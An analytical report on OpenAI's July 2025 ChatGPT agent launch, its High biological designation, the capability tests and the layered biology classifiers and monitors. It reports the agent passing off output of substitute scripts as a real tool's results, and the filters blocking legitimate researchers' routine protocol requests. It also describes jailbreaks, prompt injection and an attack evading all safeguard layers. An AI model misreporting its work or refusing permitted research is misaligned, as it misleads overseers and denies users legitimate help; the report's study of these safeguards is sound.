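# What the High biological designation changed in the July 2025 launch of ChatGPT agent

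## What was launched, and what does a High designation require?

ChatGPT agent is an AI system that OpenAI released on 17 July 2025. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and the system uses its own computer to search the web, click through sites, run code and produce a report or spreadsheet. It was the first product that OpenAI launched as "High" in biological and chemical capability. The label comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its own policy on AI risks that could kill or severely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Under that policy, OpenAI may release a High product to the public only once safeguards against the risk are in place.

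ChatGPT agent and its High biological designation arrived on the same day, so their effects are easy to confuse. The launch came with filters on biological content, bans for users who sought help with biological weapons, a rollout that depended on the user's subscription, no access yet in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, and tight limits on what the agent's code terminal could fetch from the internet. Some of these measures followed from the designation, while others would have come with any agent that can work inside a person's email account. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of the product and the rules, and a way to decide what caused each feature.

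### The product

*Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), OpenAI's launch post, lists the agent's tools. A visual browser presents web pages as a person would see them and lets the agent click, scroll and type. A text browser handles pages that only need reading. A terminal runs code. Direct API access lets the agent request data from other software without going through a web page, and "connectors" let it read from a user's apps, such as Gmail or GitHub. These tools share one virtual computer that keeps its state, so the agent can download a file from the web, process it in the terminal and view the result in the browser. The user can interrupt at any time and takes over the browser to log in to websites. The agent asks permission before making a purchase or taking any other consequential action.

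Much of ChatGPT agent came from two earlier OpenAI products, Operator and deep research. Operator, released in January 2025 as a research preview, used a remote browser to run errands online. InfoQ (2025) reported that its model was derived from GPT-4o and worked by repeatedly looking at the screen, reasoning about it and acting. In May, OpenAI replaced that model with one based on o3, a newer reasoning model (OpenAI, 2025). Deep research, released in February 2025, read many web sources and wrote long reports. Operator could use websites but could not analyse anything in depth or write a detailed report, while deep research could not click around a site to refine its results or reach anything behind a login. OpenAI had also noticed people giving Operator tasks that suited deep research better.

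The combined agent could read material behind a login, continue researching, run calculations on what it found and deliver the result as an editable file. On BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of finding obscure information on the web, it scored 68.9%, 17.4 percentage points above deep research. The ability to find scattered sources was also a factor in the biological assessment. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document released the same day, describes the agent as a new model in the o3 family. The launch therefore changed both the model and the tools, which makes it harder to separate their effects.

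The tools brought risks unrelated to biology. A web page can contain hidden instructions meant to take over an agent, an attack known as prompt injection, and an agent with access to someone's email can leak more than a plain chatbot. It can also buy the wrong thing. OpenAI wrote at launch that the expanded tools and broader audience raised the overall risk, so it strengthened Operator's controls.

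### The rules

The launch fell under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. It sets a High threshold and, above it, a Critical threshold in three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it can meaningfully help a novice, defined as anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field, to create a known biological or chemical threat. A model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole production of a threat without human intervention. At that level, OpenAI must halt development until it has written adequate standards.

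OpenAI counts help as "meaningful" if it goes beyond what a novice could have got from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. This baseline is fixed, so a model can't fall below the threshold just because last year's chatbots were nearly as helpful.

OpenAI tests every frontier model that it plans to release, and any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability. It would therefore have run biological tests on ChatGPT agent whether or not it went on to designate the agent High. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders appointed by the chief executive or a delegate. The group may decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for deeper research. Under the framework, the group makes a holistic judgement on all the evidence, including the test scores.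 This allowed OpenAI to treat the agent as High as a precaution.

A High finding in biology requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misuse that meet its High standard before it releases the model outside the company. It also requires security controls of the same standard, which apply even while the model is still in development. These controls include encryption, strict limits on which employees can reach a model, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. A High rating in any area may also lead to a report on the risk that the model itself acts against its operators' wishes. The framework lists this report only as a potential response, and the agent's public system card has no section on it. OpenAI also commits to publishing information about the safeguards on any model past the High threshold, which is presumably why the agent's system card describes its biological safeguards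 at such length.

A Safeguards Report makes the case that the safeguards are good enough. It describes how the launch could lead to severe harm, matches each path to harm with protections, gives evidence of how well those protections work and estimates the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group can then conclude that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release. Through the third option, a finding about biology could change who gets a product, when they get it, or which tools it includes. The group has instructions to keep its demands as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, which probably makes it more likely to propose filters than to propose cancelling features.

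The group only advises. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and may accept any remaining risk or decide without the group's participation. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, graded the policy's provisions on a scale from "allow" to "demand" and concluded that it requests some safety measures but demands none. Part of that verdict would apply to any voluntary policy, since no company document can enforce itself. Their narrower point, that leadership is free to reject the group's safety advice, is harder to dismiss. Nothing public suggests that leadership did so in July 2025. OpenAI reported that it treated the launch as High on the group's recommendation, and that the group found the safeguards sufficient.

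Version 2 also allowed OpenAI to release a model rated High under certain conditions. The earlier rules, which appear on the scorecard in OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), allowed release only if a model scored "medium" or lower after mitigation, and Fortune (2025) contrasted the April policy with that older promise. The change is partly in how OpenAI rates models. The old score took a model's mitigations into account, whereas the new rating describes what the model could do without them, and OpenAI judges the safeguards separately.

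### What counts as enough

OpenAI can argue that its misuse safeguards suffice by covering every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one of three claims. The *robustness* claim is that users cannot get dangerous help from the model because it refuses, and its refusals withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat them. The *usage monitoring* claim is that the model may sometimes help, but automated systems and human reviewers will stop or catch the user before the misuse reaches an unacceptable scale. The *trust-based access* claim is that the people who get the model will not use it for severe harm, which OpenAI might support with identity checks or long-standing customer relationships.

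OpenAI based its case for ChatGPT agent's safeguards on robustness and a form of monitoring that it called enforcement. It also made a claim that it called "access control", which concerned the theft of an unrestricted version of the model, not the selection of trustworthy customers. OpenAI did not publicly present the agent's rollout as trust-based access. A release that reaches some subscribers before others can resemble trust-based access, and the framework names gradual release to wider groups among the measures that could support such a claim. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life-sciences model, later included a section on trust-based access among its safeguards.

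Under each claim, the framework gives examples such as refusal training, automatic blocking, account bans and rate limits. OpenAI calls these illustrative and warns against reading them as a checklist for any given launch. The framework does not require OpenAI to withhold a product from a region, disable a tool or release to one subscription tier before another. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch judged the new version clearly better than the old but criticized this looseness. It objected that the passages on safeguards set no level of assurance and so commit OpenAI to little.

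OpenAI was a little more concrete a month before the launch, in a footnote to *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (18 June 2025). It explained that its review of high-risk launches could lead it to delay a release, limit who can use the model or turn off certain features, even if users were disappointed. For a model with High biological capability, OpenAI promised safeguards that would keep users from gaining expert abilities, but it did not commit to any of those three steps.

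Still, the July launch has a possible example of each of the three. A delay would show in the launch's timing. A limit on users might explain the order in which subscribers got the agent, or the European countries left out. OpenAI also held back features by switching off ChatGPT's memory for the agent and restricting the terminal's network access. The resemblance is only suggestive, since companies stage releases and hold back features for many reasons.

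### Four tests of what the designation caused

The rules do not specify any product change, so linking the designation to a particular feature requires other evidence. Four tests help, but each can mislead.

The most direct way to tell whether a feature came from the High designation is to check what OpenAI said it was for. The system card helps because it discusses the risks of an agent product and the biological safeguards in separate parts. For instance, it gives prompt injection as the reason for switching off memory. A feature's absence from the biological part is also some evidence that it wasn't a biological safeguard, since OpenAI had committed to describing its safeguards for a High model and had every incentive to advertise them. But a stated reason is still the company's own account, and a measure can serve two purposes when OpenAI mentions only one. The biological part is also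 a public summary of the internal Safeguards Report and leaves out details that might help an attacker. On some points OpenAI gave no reason; for example, it wrote only that it was still working on access for the European Economic Area and Switzerland.

The framework usually did not require a specific feature, because OpenAI committed to a result and left the means open. The agent needed some safeguards against misuse before release, but the framework did not prescribe a particular filter design. A feature that OpenAI was free to omit may therefore still be the one it chose to meet the requirement. The required result can also change. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that it announces the change, judges that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival.

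In January 2025, OpenAI rated Operator Low for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. Even so, InfoQ reported that Operator made users take over to enter their passwords and refused banking transactions. The High biological designation is therefore a poor explanation for ChatGPT agent doing much the same. OpenAI kept the same layered approach to safety when it moved Operator to o3 in May.

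Comparing the agent with earlier products can mislead in either direction. The agent added a terminal to what Operator could do, so limits on the terminal were new in July whatever their purpose. A biological safeguard may also predate the High designation, so finding it on an earlier product does not rule out biology as the reason for it. Under the framework, work on safeguards begins once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. OpenAI reported in June that initial versions of its biology plan were already running on many of its models, including o3, which it placed below High.

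The remaining test is whether OpenAI kept a feature on later High launches, as it should have if the High rating required that feature. Some protections have lasted. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), on the flagship that OpenAI released in November 2026, describes both refusals by the model and separate biological classifiers around it. But a safeguard may survive because it is already built, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that most launches might need few new safeguards beyond those already in place. A feature may also disappear because something better replaced it, and OpenAI said from the start that several of the agent's restrictions were open to review.

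Later launches also face pressures that this one did not. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a further framework to show how its practices fit Californian and European Union law, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that in September the company rated a model Critical for the first time, for cybersecurity. A restriction on a 2026 model may therefore have more to do with the law or cybersecurity than with biology. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI also said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, the standard for these designations.

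## Why was the agent treated as High without definitive evidence?

OpenAI treated the launch of ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution, writing that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could help a novice make a biological weapon. Its earlier models had already come close to the High threshold, and the agent was a small step beyond them. OpenAI reasoned that each recent improvement might look minor, but several together could push a model past the threshold.

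OpenAI had warned for months that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology. Its February 2025 system card for deep research said that several biology tests put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known threats, and that it expected them to cross that line soon. It still rated deep research Medium. OpenAI repeated the warning in April, when it released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. The Safety Advisory Group decided that neither model reached High. Both could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but OpenAI considered the risk limited because such experts already know so much. By June, OpenAI expected upcoming models to reach High. *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected this of some of o3's successors. A High designation that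 summer was therefore likely, though it was unclear which release would receive it.

OpenAI also admitted in June that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon. It did not think it acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, argued that biology calls for particular caution because materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear or radiological ones (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*). In his view, safety therefore depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. An agent without safeguards could make the knowledge easier to obtain.

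### What the tests found

For several of its tests, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of the agent, trained not to refuse, so that the scores would reflect what the model could do. OpenAI treats these scores as a lower bound on the model's capability, since better prompting or longer runs might raise them. Web access can inflate scores, because an agent that can browse may find the answers online instead of working them out, a problem OpenAI calls contamination.

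The agent's best result came on a test of 108 open-ended questions about laboratory protocols. Each question takes a published protocol, introduces a serious error, describes the failed experiment and asks how to fix it. OpenAI gave the same test to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory work, whose median score was 42%, with a "consensus" baseline of 54%. The agent scored higher than any other model in the comparison but lower than the median scientist. In April, OpenAI had placed o3 below High even though it reported a score of 43%, just above the median, for a helpful-only version with browsing. It lowered o3's figure in July after removing more contamination. OpenAI therefore treated the agent as High even though its score was lower than the one published for o3 in April.

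SecureBio, a biosecurity research organization, supplied 350 unpublished questions on troubleshooting virology experiments, some of which require reading images. The agent did no better on these than earlier models. All the models beat the human average of 40%, including the much older GPT-4o, so OpenAI could not use that average to tell a High model from one it had released without such concern. By August, OpenAI had switched to a harder version in which more than one answer could be correct. The median expert scored 22.1% on it, and every model OpenAI tested still did better.

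Another test covered tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working in a field or trying a procedure themselves. OpenAI wrote the multiple-choice questions with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents, and never published them, so they could not have been in the models' training data. All the models beat 63%, the score of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, but none reached the experts' consensus score of 80%. Browsing raised scores somewhat. In August o3 still held the top score, so the agent had apparently not overtaken it.

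The remaining tests showed little difference between the two models. On long-form questions covering five stages of creating a biological threat, the agent and o3 with browsing both scored above 20% in every category, but OpenAI had warned in April that this test was nearing saturation, the point where scores are too high to be informative. Experts from Signature Science, a national-security contractor, examined whether the agent could help design a new kind of weapon, which is relevant to the Critical threshold. They found it could summarize the published literature well but added no significant help beyond existing resources. In cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, the agent performed at about o3's level, and OpenAI did not treat it as High in either.

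### SecureBio's assessment

Eight members of SecureBio's AI group also tested a helpful-only agent through the ChatGPT interface to see whether it could answer questions that o3 could not. They chose "hard" questions, which o3 had answered correctly in at most three of ten attempts, and "control" questions, which o3 and other leading models always got right. They took 15 hard questions and 10 controls from the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's exam in practical virology. The agent answered the controls correctly and failed the hard questions, as o3 had.

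The result was different on World-Class Biology, a benchmark of very difficult questions written by experienced biologists. SecureBio picked ten questions that depended on thorough literature searches, where the answer might appear in only one publication. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. This was the clearest numerical gain over o3 in the assessment, but it came from only ten questions, chosen partly because o3 usually got them wrong, which guaranteed o3 a low score. The result is good evidence that the agent could find some answers that o3 missed, but weak evidence of how much better it was overall.

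Two further benchmarks produced almost no usable results. SecureBio chose five hard and five control questions from each of its unpublished tests on human pathogens and molecular biology, but the product apparently changed during testing. The agent had been carrying out long chains of searching, reasoning and running code, but it began to answer after a single reasoning step of about 15 seconds, and its scores fell below o3's. The comparison with o3 therefore looks sound on only 35 questions, from two other benchmarks.

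SecureBio also gave the agent practical tasks on a computer. It almost always got a perfect score when writing code to design DNA fragments for a common laboratory technique, though a helpful-only o3 also got a perfect score on that task in results OpenAI published in August. The agent partly succeeded in a simulated attempt to obtain a pathogen, avoiding an error that earlier models had made. When it failed to install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and passed off their output as the real tool's results. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same after similar failures.

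Two SecureBio virologists then spent about ten hours testing the agent manually. They found that its citations were more accurate than those of earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to find, and that it could handle several connected requests in one conversation. Overall, SecureBio judged that the agent outperformed o3 on tasks that benefited from gathering and analysing many sources, and roughly matched it on tasks that benefited little. SecureBio considered some of the resulting abilities qualitatively new and particularly useful to someone with bad intentions.

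The gain therefore came largely from the research ability around which OpenAI had built the product, so the designation depended partly on the agent's design. It is harder to say how much of the gain was new in July, because SecureBio's published numerical comparisons are with o3 rather than deep research, which had been reading and combining many web sources since February.

### Seven experts and the missing novice

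OpenAI also invited seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to use a helpful-only agent for three to five hours each and fill out a survey. On knowledge tasks, such as retrieving or troubleshooting a protocol, they rated it about as good as a subject-matter expert. It did worse when it had to act, for example by operating biological design tools, partly because of incomplete responses and technical glitches. On average, the experts rated its success at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10.

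The agent's usefulness depended heavily on the user. The experts thought it could substantially help graduate students, and researchers from other disciplines who already had laboratory experience and judgement. It might reduce days of research to minutes for these people. An undergraduate with some knowledge of biology would still lack practical skills and the judgement to spot mistakes. The agent made enough mistakes to set even a semi-experienced person back by months and thousands of dollars. The experts worried most about a resourceful, persistent novice.

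The High threshold concerns people with only basic technical training, but the experts' strongest finding was about users with more training, and their doubts were about the users the threshold describes. Their answers are also impressions formed over a few hours, with no comparison group. OpenAI ran a separate study of novices but left the safeguards on, so the results could not show how much the underlying model would have helped them.

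### A decision about a series of models

The system card for the agent gives expert scores for comparison but sets no score at which a model becomes High. The Safety Advisory Group instead judges the evidence as a whole. In February, OpenAI described "indicators" that linked test results to possible risk levels, but even these only prompted the group to look further.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-5 also suggests that the July decision was a matter of judgement. In August 2025 it treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High while writing that the model remained "on the cusp" of the threshold. It did so mainly to prepare the organization for future updates that might be more capable. SecureBio found the GPT-5 model broadly similar to o3 in biology. In the same round of testing, o3, which OpenAI had placed below High, scored 42.0% on the demanding Virology Capabilities Test, nearly twice the 22.6% scored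 by human experts answering questions tailored to their specialities. Either such scores are a poor guide to what a novice could do with a model, or o3 was closer to High than its rating implied, and OpenAI's published results aren't enough to tell which.

OpenAI based the designation on the accumulated risk of a series of similar models. The tests showed no jump in biological capability, so such a jump cannot explain the safeguards that came with the agent. If OpenAI had applied the same caution in April, o3 would have been the first High launch. The agent could also have launched without the designation, with much the same abilities, if OpenAI had waited until August to make the decision.

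Since o3 and the agent differed little on most biology tests but only the agent was treated as High, a difference in their biological safeguards is more likely to reflect the designation than it would if the agent had been far more capable. The agent's new tools could also explain part of any difference. OpenAI's readiness may have affected when it first applied the designation, because a company that has spent months building safeguards can call a borderline model High without having to delay its release. Nothing OpenAI published shows that this was a factor in July, though its reasoning about GPT-5 makes the idea plausible.

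The precaution later became routine at OpenAI. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models that OpenAI released a year after the agent. OpenAI treated all three as High in biology and chemistry, including a smaller one built for speed and low cost.

### Prudence or a threshold that is hard to measure

Many commentators approved of the decision. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, argued for using safeguards when they might be needed, without waiting for proof that they are. Nikki Teran, a consultant to the biosecurity programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, presented the precautionary rating as a model for other developers in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, but noted that the real test would be how the protections performed in use. Barak thought that releasing the agent without such protections would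 have been "deeply irresponsible". He also went further than the system card in calling the risk "very real", although he agreed that nobody could be sure whether the agent would enable a novice.

Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* credited OpenAI for its caution but pointed out that the public was relying on the goodwill of AI companies. Voluntary precautions protect only against models from companies that choose to take them, and the newsletter noted that a week earlier Elon Musk's xAI had released Grok 4 without any safety information.

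The other reading is that OpenAI had to rely on precaution because nobody knows how to measure the threshold. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) is the best statement of this view, though it predates the launch and responds to a decision by a rival, Anthropic. In May 2025 Anthropic had activated stronger protections for its model Claude Opus 4, saying it could not clearly rule out a comparable level of risk. Ho and Berg examined the biological testing of eight AI companies and concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They argued that a poor score is reassuring evidence that a model adds little risk, but a good score is ambiguous because written tests leave out so much of the real work.

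Some of their criticisms apply directly to the tests OpenAI used on the agent. In the protocol questions, for instance, a model has to find errors that the test's designers planted in published procedures. It is unclear how closely these resemble the errors people make in a laboratory, and a would-be attacker could look up the correct version. Multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge cannot measure physical skill with laboratory equipment. Such tests also provide little evidence about whether someone could get access to a suitable laboratory without attracting attention. Ho and Berg thought sceptics sometimes overstated these obstacles, but agreed that the existing tests had not fully addressed them.

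In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin and colleagues called for more precise accounts of how AI would increase the risk of physical harm, and for experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions. They warned policymakers against relying on assessments that lack theoretical validity or rigour. By that standard, a few hours of expert impressions and a ten-question comparison with o3 are weak support for a lasting classification, even if they are enough for a temporary one.

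The two readings are compatible. Ho and Berg judged Anthropic's decision largely justified because the tests left the danger plausible, and the same reasoning supports OpenAI's choice in July. It also makes OpenAI's decision not to treat o3 as High harder to defend, since the company had described its models as on the cusp then too. Better evidence would probably have to come from trials in which people attempt harmless laboratory work with and without a model's help. OpenAI wrote in June that it was investing in such studies. Ho and Berg cautioned that even these could mislead. A trial that supplies a working laboratory may exaggerate how much a model helps, while a short one may miss what a determined person could achieve over many months.

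## How did the biological safeguards on the agent work?

OpenAI used three layers of safeguards to keep the agent from giving users dangerous biological help. It trained the model to withhold such help, ran a fast filter that picked out content about biology, and had a second AI model judge whether that content was safe to show. The filter and the second model covered all of the agent's traffic, including conversations unrelated to biology. OpenAI said it implemented these safeguards because it was treating the launch as High. They are therefore the clearest result of the designation, although earlier versions of some were already running on other models.

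### The harms OpenAI planned for

To decide what kind of help to block, OpenAI first worked with outside specialists in biosecurity and virology to write a threat model, an account of who might misuse the agent and how. It covers two routes to harm. In one, a novice uses the agent to acquire or make a known biological threat and deploy it, which is the danger that defines the High threshold. In the other, the agent directly helps an expert create, modify and deploy a known threat.

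OpenAI's safeguards also covered help to experts, which the High threshold does not measure. In April, OpenAI had considered o3's help to experts a limited risk, but by July its advisers had identified such help as a separate concern, and OpenAI addressed it before launch. This probably made the safeguards stricter for professionals, because if OpenAI had been worried only about novices, it could have considered allowing material that only a trained virologist could use.

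OpenAI and its advisers then mapped the stages by which someone might obtain or modify a known respiratory virus and turn it into a weapon. They called a step critical if failing at it would stop or severely delay an attacker, many kinds of attackers would face it, and AI could play a central role in helping with it. OpenAI used these steps to decide which weaknesses in its own systems to fix first.

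The mapping suggested that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months. One leaked answer would therefore matter much less than a reliable way to get many, so OpenAI focused on preventing universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many questions. The filters judged each exchange as it happened, so Teran was only partly right to describe the approach as detecting prolonged misuse instead of trying to block every potentially dangerous question. The long timescale mattered more for account bans, because it gave OpenAI time to notice a persistent user.

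### Three categories of biological content

OpenAI used the threat model to write a taxonomy, with three main categories, that told both the model and the filters what to look for:

- **Biological weaponization** is help that OpenAI associates with real weapons work and that is unlikely to have a legitimate use. One example is disguising an order for DNA from the checks that suppliers run.
- **High-risk dual-use biology** is help that would make a meaningful difference to someone designing, modifying, growing, stabilizing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent.
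- **Low-risk dual-use biology** is general explanation that would not directly equip anyone to run an experiment or acquire materials.

Teran compared the categories to red, yellow and green traffic lights. The difficult category is high-risk dual use, which by OpenAI's definition can include research on vaccines and medicines. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may want the same protocol. Because the taxonomy sorts content by what it would enable, a good reason for asking does not make a detailed protocol low-risk.

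OpenAI trained the agent to refuse every request for weaponization help and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. In its June post on biology, OpenAI had named virology experiments, immunology and genetic engineering as examples of dual use. It considered step-by-step instructions and help with failed laboratory work risky in the wrong hands, and planned to give the general public high-level insights instead. Under these rules, a biology student could still ask how a virus replicates or how a vaccine produces immunity, but could expect the agent to withhold a detailed protocol for modifying a virus or advice on why an attempt to grow one had failed.

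Outside specialists later drew a similar boundary. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a SecureBio test of what models refuse, places detailed information on general virus engineering methods in a category that models should withhold from the public but provide to verified researchers. OpenAI was still building its trusted access programme when the agent launched, so verified researchers could not use a less restricted version.

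### One request through the system

If a graduate student asks the agent to read recent papers on growing a laboratory virus and write a step-by-step protocol, the topical classifier, a fast filter, checks only whether the message concerns biology. Because it does, the message goes to the reasoning monitor, a slower model that identifies which category of the taxonomy, if any, the content belongs to. A request to book a hotel would normally not reach the monitor. The system can block a prompt at this point as well as an answer.

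As the agent works, the system also scans its external tool calls, such as requests to a browser. This check matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent might do something harmful during a task and still finish with an innocuous summary.

Because of its training, the model should respond to this request by explaining in general terms how laboratories grow viruses, without giving the protocol. The system then scans the final output. The monitor should class a general answer as low-risk, and the student will see it. If the model has written out the protocol, the monitor should class the answer as high-risk and block it, leaving the student with no answer. The block can also lead to a review of the account.

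### How often each layer worked

OpenAI tested the model's training without the filters, using two sets of prompts. One came from people with PhDs relevant to biosafety who were trying to extract forbidden material. The other resembled real user traffic, but OpenAI had filtered it heavily to leave mainly dual-use and weaponization requests. A response counted as safe if the model refused or kept to harmless generalities. In August, OpenAI published results for o3 and GPT-5's reasoning model on the same two sets.

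| Model | Safe responses to expert red-team prompts | Safe responses to filtered, production-like prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 77.9% | 90.5% |
| o3 | 82.9% | 89.9% |
| ChatGPT agent (release candidate) | 87.9% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5's reasoning model | 92.1% | 95.7% |

On the production-like prompts, the agent gave an unsafe response 3.1% of the time, compared with 10.1% for o3. The two models were about equally capable in biology, so the gap probably comes from extra safety training, although three months of ordinary improvement could explain some of it.

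OpenAI reported the filters' recall (the share of relevant content they catch) and precision (the share of flagged content that is relevant). It tested the topical classifier on material representing ordinary traffic and set it to catch at least 95% of biology content. The classifier's recall was 96.0% and its precision was 73.7%.

OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on a harder set of examples, which included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and cases on the border between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Biology experts labelled each example by hand. The monitor's recall was 83.8% and its precision was 64.7%. OpenAI wrote that it had prioritized recall and accepted that the system would sometimes block safe uses.

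These rates look low beside the standard that OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke set in June. According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), he thought that even "one in 100,000 performance" would not be sufficient and that OpenAI needed near perfection. But he expected human reviewers to catch harmful uses that the automated systems missed, and OpenAI had chosen the monitor's test cases for their difficulty. The monitor's recall on them is therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary attempt at misuse would succeed.

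### What happens when the layers combine

To stop harmful content, the classifier must recognize it as biology and the monitor must then judge it unsafe. If the two fail independently, they catch 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80%, and miss about 20%. Training alone failed on 12.1% of the expert red-team prompts, which were the hardest. If the classifier and monitor also miss 20% of those failures, a rough estimate is that about 2.4% of the expert prompts get past every layer, compared with about 0.6% of the production-like prompts.

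The 2.4% depends on the assumption that prompts that get past the model are no more likely than others to get past the monitors. Without it, the published rates are compatible with anywhere from 0% to 12.1% of the hardest prompts getting through. Whether the two monitors fail independently of each other matters much less, because their combined catch rate would stay between about 80% and 84% however their failures overlapped.

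The layers' failures probably overlap. OpenAI used one taxonomy both to train the model and to build the filters, so a mistake in it could affect every layer. AI models also tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models improve, and warned of correlated failures when AI systems oversee one another. This research is only indirect evidence about the agent, since choosing the same wrong exam answer is different from missing the same jailbreak.

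OpenAI measured the classifier's 96% recall against "synthetic" labels, presumably generated by another model, whereas biology experts labelled the monitor's test. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when the judge would make the same mistake. The classifier may therefore have missed more biology than OpenAI's figure suggests.

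FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization that tested the agent before launch, found three weaknesses that let it get past some layers of the safeguards but not all, which suggests the layers were at least partly independent. But the safeguards relied so heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use that this monitoring could become a single point of failure.

Later tests also had mixed results. OpenAI reused the agent's monitors for GPT-5 and checked 60 examples of attacks that had got past the model's training. It found that the monitor would have blocked 58, and it attributed the other two to grading errors. However, the UK government's AI Security Institute found one attack that evaded every layer. In 2026 SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its biological classifiers turned off, and the model rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. Every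 version with the full production safeguards refused them, so in this case the outer layers made up for a serious failure in the model's training.

Even if the failures were independent, the 2.4% would not describe normal traffic, because the three rates behind it come from three different sets of material, two of which consist of cases that OpenAI selected for their difficulty. The classifier's results also don't show how well it recognizes *dangerous* biology, which might be easier to spot than biology in general, or harder if someone has disguised it. The monitor's test may already account for some of the overlap between failures, because it includes jailbreaks that had succeeded before.

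An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 2.4% chance of success, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed at least once in 29 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and one success would yield only one answer, while the threat model assumes an attacker needs many. Still, the calculation shows why OpenAI did not rely on filters alone. Each blocked attempt gives it another chance to notice the account.

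### What over-blocking costs legitimate users

About 26 of every 100 items that the classifier flagged as biology were about something else, but these mistakes are fairly harmless because a flag only sends the content to the monitor for a closer look. If the monitor wrongly flags content as dangerous, the user may not get an answer. The monitor's precision was 64.7%, so about 35 of every 100 items it flagged as dangerous were acceptable.

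That ratio comes from a test full of borderline cases. The monitor is less likely to misclassify an ordinary biology question, but ordinary questions are far more common than dangerous ones. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 biology exchanges are harmful, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the rest. With a recall of 83.8%, it would stop about 84 harmful exchanges and about 1,000 legitimate ones, or 12 legitimate exchanges for every harmful one. These rates of harm and false alarms are invented because OpenAI published neither, but any filter for something rare has the same problem.

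Before launch, OpenAI's expert red teamers, whose main task was to extract dangerous answers, also reported 25 cases in which the agent seemed unnecessarily conservative in safe conversations about biology. OpenAI later acknowledged in a help page, *Life science research special access program*, that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

Users have complained about the same thing on OpenAI's forum. In *Terms of use and Usage policies for scientific protocols*, a researcher listed some laboratory equipment, asked for the best DNA sequencing protocol and got only a notice that OpenAI had limited access to the content for safety reasons. The same user complained again about a year later in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*. Others in that thread described similar trouble, including a virologist in Taiwan whose university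 had no institutional account through which to apply for trusted access. The complaints show that the problem extended to routine laboratory work, but they can't show how common wrongful blocks were, because these people were using other OpenAI products or did not mention the agent, and frustrated users are the most likely to post.

OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* now tells users that a notice about an extra check does not by itself mean they have broken the company's rules. It suggests narrowing a blocked request, and contacting support if the system repeatedly blocks something clearly benign.

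OpenAI also had reason not to make the filters stricter. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, summarizing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that executives had told staff that models should not refuse so often that they blocked health researchers. Yet employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release, and some users received step-by-step instructions. The same system can block one person's sequencing protocol and still give someone else dangerous instructions.

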